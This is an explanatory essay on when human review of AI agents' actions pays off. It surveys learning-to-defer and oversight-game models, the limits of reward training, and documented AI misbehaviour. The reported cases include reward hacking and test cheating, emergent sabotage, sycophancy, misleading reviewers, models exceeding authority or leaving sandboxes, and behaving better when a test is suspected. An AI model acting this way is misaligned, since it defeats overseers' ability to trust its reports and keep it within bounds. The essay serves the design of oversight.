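The retailer's reviewers would fail that test, but accuracy is the wrong measure when letting a wrong order through costs 25 times as much as blocking a sound one. In 1,000 orders, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false block rate stops three wrong orders and about ten sound ones, so fewer orders end correctly than without review. But stopping the three wrong orders saves $15,000, while the false blocks cost about $2,000 and the reviews cost $10,000, leaving the retailer about $3,000 ahead.

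### The Oversight Game

Learning-to-defer methods treat the human expert as fixed, whereas *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a person who also adapts. At each step, a trained agent, which the game doesn't alter, proposes an action. A layer around the agent chooses either to act ("play") or to defer ("ask"), and at the same time the person chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

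The main result is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some situation, the person is no worse off. This holds under two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which a single shared quantity, the potential, rises or falls by exactly as much as either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. The second is that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked more often.

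If the agent gains when it stops asking, the potential has not fallen. The person's change in value equals the change in the potential plus a private term, which cannot fall when the agent stops asking, under the second assumption. The person's value therefore does not fall either. A designer can satisfy both assumptions by giving the two players the same score, with a large deduction for unsafe actions and small deductions for asking and overseeing.

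Overman and Bayati also show that, with that shared score and provided some way of playing is perfectly safe, the safe policy with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player alone can reduce oversight without making the system unsafe. The guarantee weakens considerably when the players' scores differ slightly. If each player's score can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the person may lose up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the future. In one of their tests γ is 0.99, which makes the maximum loss 400κ.

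In their more realistic test, two copies of a language model learned the two roles on 114 simulated tasks with tools, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. However, a language model played the person, and the simulation specified in advance which steps were risky and how much harm they could do. The retailer would have to supply that information itself.

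In the game, the person also can't stop an agent that chooses to act, so the game doesn't describe an approval gate. It is more useful for deciding when an agent should ask before taking an action it could otherwise take without approval, such as issuing an odd but small refund.

### Where expected cost misleads

A low expected loss per payment can include a small chance of a loss that the company would not survive. Suppose the retailer has $4 million in reserves and lets its agent make payments of $10 million, one in a million of which goes irretrievably to the wrong account. The expected loss is $10 per payment. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate would prevent $6 of that loss at a cost of $60, so under the rule the review is not worthwhile. But at ten payments a day for ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 3.6%. That mistake would bankrupt the retailer, and it could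 not recover the loss from its savings on reviews. The retailer would do better to decide first what chance of ruin it will accept, then choose the lowest-cost arrangement within that limit.

The loss from an irreversible mistake, L, should be treated as finite, even when it is very large. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, retracts an argument that depended on treating it as infinite. The argument was that lowering an AI system's error rate could never justify letting it publish instead of only review, because a wrong publication is so much more harmful than a wrong review. The paper now accepts that if it is 10,000 times as harmful, an error rate 10,000 times lower gives the same expected loss. It still requires a human, or a recorded override, to bear final responsibility, but as a constraint that ranks above expected loss. That seems right. A company can reasonably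 hold that some decisions belong to a person, but it should say so openly instead of inflating L to justify the rule.

The formula also leaves out losses to other people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) mentions patients, litigants and users of the scientific record, who are harmed by undetected errors and never appear before the institution that made them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make a similar point about harms outside a firm's accounts. If the agent wrongly refuses a $200 refund, the retailer's own L is close to zero, so no error rate would justify a review. If the customer's $200 is counted as a loss, review is worthwhile once more than 2.5% of refusals are wrong.

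For a new agent, p is often a guess. Mitchell and colleagues argue that thorough testing of an agent's behaviour over many steps costs more than most deployers can afford. Estimating p from records takes time when the action is rare, and a small difference in p can change whether review is worth its cost. For example, contract review with a 60% catch rate is worth its cost if p is above 0.25%, which is half the retailer's estimate. It makes sense to apply the rule with the highest and lowest plausible values of p and, if the results differ, to review actions while gathering more evidence.

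The error rate probably isn't constant either. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined two sets of records of agents at work. In both, a model that included an agent's recent errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. In one session, a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong place although an earlier search had found it, and later wrongly reported that a setup step was missing. The analysis is exploratory, and one of the two data sets had only 52 incidents in the sessions used for testing. In the earlier example of the retailer's misread returns policy, 10% of refunds are wrong, which raises the benefit of reviewing one from $0.60 to $12. Refunds are worth reviewing for as long as that lasts.

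### When a hard limit is better than review

A hard limit stops every action beyond it, wrong or sound, and staff then have to do the sound ones themselves. Whether this is better than review depends on what the work costs them. For the retailer's contract changes, the expected costs are:

| Arrangement | Expected cost per contract change |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | $200 |
| Agent with a reviewer who catches 60% | $140 |
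| Agent with a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $233 |
| Software blocks the agent and staff do the work | Whatever the work costs, including staff's own mistakes |

The second and third figures are the $60 cost of review plus the loss from mistakes the reviewer misses. If staff can handle a contract change for $150 more than the agent, the retailer should keep the agent if its reviewers catch 60% of mistakes and block it if they catch 13.6%. Using the agent with the weak reviewer is the worst choice, and also the one most likely to look responsible from outside.

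The case for limits is stronger where the possible loss is ruinous, because a limit caps the loss even if nobody knows p or d. A retailer that blocks payments above $100,000 knows it can't lose more than that on a single payment. A cap on the day's total also limits the loss from a repeated error, and it suits refunds particularly well because reviewing them one by one costs more than it saves.

Limits also hold when reviewers are tired or someone is trying to deceive them. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the screening program sent 88% of the harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attack didn't start to succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A payment limit doesn't weaken as requests increase, and a fraudster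 can't get past it by persuading a reviewer.

Yan and colleagues rely first on permissions and separate environments, and use supervision for the decisions that remain. The retailer should set limits that sound actions seldom reach, and require a slower process, with more than one person, to change them. But an agent allowed to pay up to $100,000 can still send $90,000 to the wrong supplier, and only a reviewer who notices the mistake can stop that payment.

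## Why reward-based training cannot vouch for rare, costly actions

Whether a review is worth its cost depends heavily on the agent's error rate. Developers can cite high scores in training and testing as evidence that the rate is low. This is decent evidence for common, cheap actions such as refunds, but much weaker for contract changes and large payments. Reward-based training improves an agent's average score on the cases it practises on, but the retailer needs to know that the next contract won't be a disaster.

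*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a common form of this training. The model answers each question several times, and a program scores every answer. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. An outcome can influence the model only if it appears among those answers and affects the score.

### A loss too rare to train on

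Suppose a large manufacturer is training an agent to pay invoices, and the agent learns to pay without confirming a supplier's new bank details. This saves $1 of staff time per payment. But once in 50,000 payments, the new details come from a fraudster and the company loses $1 million. The average loss is $20 per payment, so skipping the check costs $19 more per payment than it saves.

The chance that a training run of 10,000 payments contains no fraud is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82%. In those runs, the habit saves $10,000 and loses nothing, so training strengthens it. In the other 18%, which contain at least one fraud, the habit appears to lose $99 or more per payment, at least five times the true average loss. The estimate is correct when averaged over many runs, but a developer usually has only one.

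Successful payments also don't reveal the danger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the real world we observe only whether a catastrophe happened, never how probable it was. A payment that narrowly escaped fraud scores the same $1 as one that was never at risk.

A longer run is of limited help, because it needs about 150,000 payments to have a 95% chance of encountering the fraud even once. The habit would be worth keeping only if the loss occurred less than once in a million payments, and the developer would need about three million payments without a loss to establish that with 95% confidence.

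Encountering the fraud once in training may not remove the habit either. The form of training described above takes the difference between each answer's score and the group's average, then divides it by the spread of scores in the group. If a developer used money as the score, and seven of eight answers gained $1 while the eighth lost money, the eighth's adjusted score would be about −2.5 whether it had lost $10 or $1 million. This is because a bigger loss also widens the spread. The model would learn about as much from the fraud as from a trivial mistake. Some versions of the method omit this division.

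The agent might still refuse to pay the fraudster, because a language model has read a good deal about invoice fraud before reward-based training begins and may apply that knowledge to a case it never practised. But developers can't tell from the training score whether it will, because in most runs an agent with the dangerous habit scores slightly higher than one without it. The 18% figure also holds only if the practice cases resemble real payments. If the developers' simulation contains no fraudsters, the agent's chance of meeting one in training is zero.

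### Low stakes and high stakes

A 2021 post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, *low stakes alignment*, gives a way to tell when this matters. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In that case, all that counts is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions, or even one, can do unacceptable damage.

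When stakes are low, continued training can correct errors that nobody foresaw. If the retailer starts selling gift cards and the agent refunds them badly, the developer can train on those refunds, and the agent should improve after wasting some money. This doesn't work for a contract that bankrupts the retailer, because the developer can train on that mistake only after the retailer is bankrupt.

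Christiano also states the idea mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before training takes account of the first, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total shortfall, compared with a system that pursues the right goals throughout, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision would then shrink towards zero as T grows. But the bound is useful only if ρ × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for learning problems simpler than training neural networks. For neural networks, Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar, assuming that developers can score every decision correctly.

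The retailer doesn't train the model, but it can correct the agent in other ways, such as by changing its instructions or permissions. For the retailer, k is therefore the number of actions the agent takes before someone notices a fault and fixes it:

| Class of action | Time until correction | Actions in that time | Cost of one mistake | Loss if every action is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | One day | 900 | $200 | $180,000 |
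| Refunds | One week | 6,300 | $200 | $1,260,000 |
| Contract changes and large payments | One week | 70 | $40,000 | $2,800,000 |
| Contract changes and large payments | 180 days | 1,800 | $40,000 | $72,000,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, and no plausible agent would get everything wrong for 180 days. Still, the table shows that small refunds are low-stakes only if the retailer notices problems quickly, since a week of unnoticed refund errors could cost more than thirty bad contracts.

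Plaut and colleagues argue that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that no single mistake is too costly. Some models assume that actions have no permanent effects, and others that the system starts afresh after each episode, which a simulated shop can do but a real one can't. The usual guarantees also concern the average. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 actions and 1,000 in its first million has cut its error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which is good progress if the mistakes are refunds. But the total number of mistakes has risen tenfold, and the total is what matters if any one of them could ruin the company.

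### Lowering the stakes

An action's stakes depend partly on the safeguards around it. If a reviewer rejects a bad contract change, the company loses some of the reviewer's time instead of $40,000, and the rejected proposal can become a training case. Making actions reversible also lowers the stakes. Railway's customers, for example, now have 48 hours to cancel a deletion.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about much more capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's safety case relies on continued training during use to keep the error rate steady, so it covers only settings where unacceptable harm would take many bad actions. In high-stakes settings, according to the paper, developers can't rely on this training to correct the system, which might behave worse on unfamiliar cases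 or might have behaved well only because it was in training. One remedy the paper suggests is to apply similar techniques to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out, which is the same principle as an approval gate.

Review lowers the stakes only to the extent that the reviewer catches mistakes. At a catch rate of 60%, the average loss from a wrong contract change falls from $40,000 to $16,000, but a mistake that gets past the reviewer still costs the full $40,000. Only a hard limit or a real ability to undo the action can reduce that loss. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. For example, a refund agent that wrongly refuses a few customers every day could do lasting damage to the retailer's reputation.

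### Results that arrive late

A refund to the wrong person may be discovered within days, but a bad delivery clause may do no harm until a strike or shortage months later, and an investment can take years to fail. Christiano acknowledges that the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback "until years later", which is why the formal argument can't use exact scores in practice.

A developer that waits for real results has little to train on. The retailer's agent gets only about 18 contract changes and large payments wrong in a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by the time most of these errors surface. It is also hard to tell which of several decisions caused a loss, since a contract can fail because of its terms, a poor supplier or bad luck.

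So developers score something they can observe sooner, such as whether a lawyer approves of the wording or whether the other side signs. These scores are proxies for what the company wants, and training raises them whether or not the contract is good. A clause that concedes too much, for example, makes the other side more likely to sign. At worst, the model learns to exploit flaws in the score, a problem called reward hacking that researchers have observed repeatedly. But a score can mislead even when the model exploits nothing. If a program marks each payment correct or incorrect, a wrong payment of $20 and a wrong payment of $90,000 both score zero, so training does not discourage the second more than the first.

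In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly say that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. They say OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but does not specify how much better each is than the next. For a payments agent, the size of those differences matters more than the ranking.

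### Confidence after training

Sending only doubtful proposals to a reviewer, as Chow's rule does, works only if the agent is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Ordinary reward-based training does little to calibrate the agent and sometimes makes its calibration worse.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) attributes part of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess has some chance of being right, so its expected score is higher than that of "I don't know". A request for clarification also scores nothing, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to ask before it makes a payment. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know"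 and one gave partial credit.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and stated the scoring rule with each question. When the rule was equivalent to losing three or nine points for each wrong answer, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. Newer models may do better, and the questions tested memory for facts, which an agent at work can usually look up.

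In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, sometimes with necessary paragraphs missing. Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised its accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37, as one would expect when an overconfident model becomes right more often. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In both settings, the trained model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a retailer that used it to choose which proposals to review might do no better than choosing at random.

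Other experiments also found overconfidence after reward-based training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training another small model on mathematics improved its accuracy but raised its measured overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that, in decision tasks, reward-based training improved accuracy more than training on example answers did, but left the model overconfident. The second paper suggests this happened because the model's expressed confidence varied little before training, which left few suitably cautious answers to reinforce. Both papers studied fairly simple rewards, and a developer who also rewards good calibration can do much better.

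### What better training can fix

Developers can deliberately add rare losses to the training cases. If they make one payment in 100 fraudulent, a run of 10,000 payments contains about 100 frauds. Scoring each fraud as a loss of $2,000 instead of $1 million keeps the average loss at $20 per payment. This solves the problem for any fraud that somebody thought to simulate. However, Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training didn't include.

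Researchers can also estimate how often a known type of failure will occur before anyone has seen it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test request was to produce a given bad response, even if the model usually answered it safely. They took the ten requests with the highest probabilities, fitted a trend to them and extended it to a much larger number of requests. In tests involving dangerous chemical and biological instructions, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time.

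That is useful to a developer deciding whether a model is ready for release, provided the test requests resemble real ones. It is too rough for many decisions about review. The retailer's contract review saves more than it costs if more than 0.25% of proposals are wrong. If an estimate of 0.5% could be ten times too high or too low, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%, so the estimate wouldn't show whether the review is worth its cost.

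Another approach is to give bad outcomes more weight. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an agent's worst result and the average of its worst 20% of runs alongside the usual average. A developer could also train on such a measure. For the manufacturer's habit, the true average is a loss of $19 per payment, and the average over the worst 20% of payments is a loss of about $99. Training on the second average would respond more strongly to a fraud that occurs, but if none occurs during training, both averages are a gain of $1.

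Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues show that for an agent that should act only when its chance of being right exceeds t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t / (1 − t) points, with one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining. A threshold of 90% requires a penalty of nine points, and the retailer's 99.8% threshold for supplier orders requires 499. No single penalty suits every customer, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the model's instructions. An agent could then have one threshold for refunds and a stricter one for orders.

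Some training methods guarantee that a system will stay within safety limits it doesn't know at the start. Plaut and colleagues note that two leading examples assume the system already has a safe way of behaving, periodically returns to its starting point, and can observe the harm from each unsafe act. A simulation can meet these conditions, but a system making live payments can't return to its starting point, and the harm from an unsafe contract may not be observable for years.

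### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to depend on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. The model gets 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that number and its stated confidence. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 points on average if it reports 60% confidence, and 0.20 if it claims to be certain. With this reward, the calibration error on the trained task was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the ordinary reward, with almost no loss of accuracy.

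Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a badly designed reward of this kind can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the penalty in Damani's reward were doubled, a model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.12 points on average by giving its best answer and reporting 30% confidence. It could score about zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting almost no confidence in it. Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in training on practical datasets. They also worked out the conditions that rule out the incentive, and Damani's original reward meets them.

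Even the improved model falls far short of what the retailer needs. Its calibration error on the six unfamiliar sets of questions was 0.21, less than half that of the ordinary model but still large. The measure is also coarse, because Damani and colleagues grouped answers into ten bands of confidence, with everything from 90% to 100% in one band. An agent could score well and still be wrong far more often than its claimed 99.8% confidence implies. Checking that claim for supplier orders would take thousands of orders with known outcomes.

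### Training an agent to ask

An agent that can ask a person for help can learn from the answer without trying the dangerous action. Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. They proved that in the worst case, the agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. However, if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's.

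*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) turns this into a general method. The agent acts on its own when a situation is close to one the mentor has already dealt with, and otherwise asks the mentor. The retailer's agent would pay a familiar supplier's usual invoice but ask about a new kind of contract clause, even if it was confident about the clause.

The guarantee depends on the mentor's judgment, so if the retailer's reviewers overlook a certain bad clause, the agent will learn to accept it too. It also depends on similar situations calling for similar actions, and fraudsters try to create exceptions. A forged invoice may differ from a genuine one only in the account number, so an agent that relies on familiarity could pay it without asking. The retailer's harness must therefore require a person to confirm any new bank details with the supplier before the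 first payment.

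## How reward-trained models have gone wrong in tests and in use

A model can earn high scores in training and still learn something its developers didn't want. Researchers have caught reward-trained models cheating on tasks, flattering users, winning approval for wrong answers and doing things nobody had authorised. Most of this evidence comes from tests, and most of the tests involve programming, so it is only a rough guide to how often a refund agent would misbehave.

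### Cheating on the task

Some of the clearest early cases are in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's o3 model two sets of programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the first set and about 30% on the second, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the second set because the model could see the whole scoring program.

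The model doesn't seem to have misunderstood what people wanted. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat hardly helped. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints METR's results for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. The figure was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer intended. METR ran each wording only 20 times, so the rise to 95% may be chance, but a retailer clearly couldn't have relied on such an instruction.

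Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with rates from the same test reported by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

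| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between these models matter to a retailer choosing between them, but the rates depend on the test as well as the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 somewhat older models. According to Rogero, one of its main findings is that a model that doesn't cheat on the standard tasks may cheat on harder ones.

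Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. A retailer that uses a program to mark its agent's work has a smaller version of this problem, because any cheating the program misses makes the error rate look lower than it is.

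### Wider effects of learning to cheat

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which gives a reason to think that reward hacking on programming tasks can spread to other behaviour. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then used rewards to train it on real coding tasks that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests, which nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to work on software for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

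Anthropic then trained the model further on human ratings of ordinary conversations. This made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly in complex tasks with tools. A company that evaluated such a model by chatting with it would therefore misjudge how it would act as an agent. Since Anthropic had deliberately taught the model about cheating, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. InternetUA reports that an August 2026 study by Anthropic also found that models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave more seriously.

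Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

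When a business's agents share a log, a gate can stop a bad proposal and still leave it where other agents will read it. The retailer should keep rejected proposals for its auditors but store them where its agents can't see them.

Evidence from real use is more limited. Rogero describes a 2026 study in which Transluce, an AI research group, searched real conversations between programmers and coding agents for cases where the agent lied about its success or weakened the checks on its work. Transluce rated nearly 2% of the conversations as severe cases. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 17.2% of them as reports of destructive actions and 3.4% as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm. The complaints show that users report such problems outside the laboratory, but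 nobody has verified them, and they can't provide an error rate because the total number of agent runs is unknown.

### Flattering the user

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

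OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

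Some expert testers also warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' ratings were a poor check on the new reward because, if people like being flattered, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the trial afterwards.

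The retailer could repeat this mistake by rewarding its agent for customer satisfaction. Customers are usually happier when they get a refund, whether or not the policy allows it, so the agent would probably learn to give refunds too readily. Satisfaction scores would then rise along with the losses. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has also warned about badly designed reward functions.

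### Winning approval for wrong answers

A reviewer can make a similar mistake while trying hard to be accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages of text. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming problems.

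Those models were small and are now old, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But later work is also concerning. Rogero reports that OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as training progressed. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked.

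An expert who knows what to look for can also be misled for a while. When Fable 5.2's results first came in, peralice skimmed the runs that the grading program had marked as cheating and thought, based on the model's explanations, that the grader had made errors. A closer look showed the grader was right. The numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, but by enough to matter. A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation of a payment could make the same mistake, so the reviewer needs to see the invoice too.

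### The risk of training on approvals

Reviewers decide on every proposal they see, and it is tempting to use those decisions to improve the agent, treating approval as a measure of correctness. A supplier of agents might train its model on approvals from many customers. The retailer could, without any training, include approved proposals as examples in the agent's instructions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a feedback loop can develop. Tired reviewers approve proposals that are fluent and easy to skim, and if training treats those approvals as successes, the agent produces more such proposals, which make careful review even less likely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval doesn't match correctness. They did not measure the full loop, but Wen's experiment supports its central step.

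The effect could be hard to see in the retailer's records. Suppose its agent gets five in every 1,000 contract changes and large payments wrong, both before and after training on approvals. After training, the mistakes are harder to spot, so reviewers catch 30% of them instead of 60%, or 1.5 per 1,000 proposals instead of three. A manager who counts rejections might conclude that the error rate has halved to 0.25%, the point at which contract review barely pays for itself, and stop reviewing. The manager would expect to lose $100 per proposal without review but would actually lose $200.

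Rejections are also poor training data. With the retailer's error rate and reviewers, about ten of every 13 rejected proposals are sound, so an agent trained on these rejections would learn mainly to avoid sound actions.

Mitchell and colleagues accept training on approvals only if someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. For the retailer, this could mean training only on cases where a second person has worked out the right answer from the original documents, without seeing the agent's explanation or the first reviewer's decision. The retailer would have far fewer cases to train on, but each would be much more useful.

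### Exceeding authority

In some failures, the agent does something it had no permission to do. The most serious known case began in OpenAI's own systems. Rogero recounts that models in training exploited an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July 2026 alerted the company. OpenAI removed their access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to use the system. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a test. A refund agent has far fewer technical abilities and far less reason to use them, but the case shows that an agent can treat a boundary as an obstacle to its task.

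In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision is evidence that a developer's tests can catch such problems before release. It also shows that a newer model can be less trustworthy, so businesses have good reason not to let their agents switch to new versions automatically.

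Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for the newer Mythos 5.2, according to "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (Help Net Security, November 2026). This behaviour matters outside laboratories because the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also used an access token it came across.

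### When a model suspects a test

The 3.1% figure is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 often suspected that it was in a test. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it thinks researchers are watching, a test will understate how often it misbehaves in use.

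peralice tested this directly with Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. In a scenario designed to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it covers only one scenario.

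Even so, a fivefold difference is large enough to matter when reading other results. If awareness of the test had reduced Mythos 5.2's rate in the weakened sandbox by the same factor, its rate without that awareness would be about 15%. That would still be a big improvement on 39%, but far too high for an agent with access to a payment system. This calculation is only illustrative, because no one has shown that the same factor applies to both tests.

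A model's statements may not reliably show whether it suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol told Apollo Research far less often than GPT-5.5 did that it knew it was in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed less often, or it may have noticed just as often and mentioned it less.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it was obvious, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse problems. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs is still probably better than one that cheats in 60%, and an untested model offers no reassurance. But a low rate is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was when models seldom recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra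 System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

### What developers can do

The most direct remedy is to repair the scoring. METR recommends that developers fix a flaw that a model has exploited instead of punishing the model. Punishment discourages the cheating that a monitor can detect, so it favours cheating that the monitor misses. Rogero finds general agreement that models cheat less when tasks are harder to exploit, though developers can't usually close every loophole. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour, but that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

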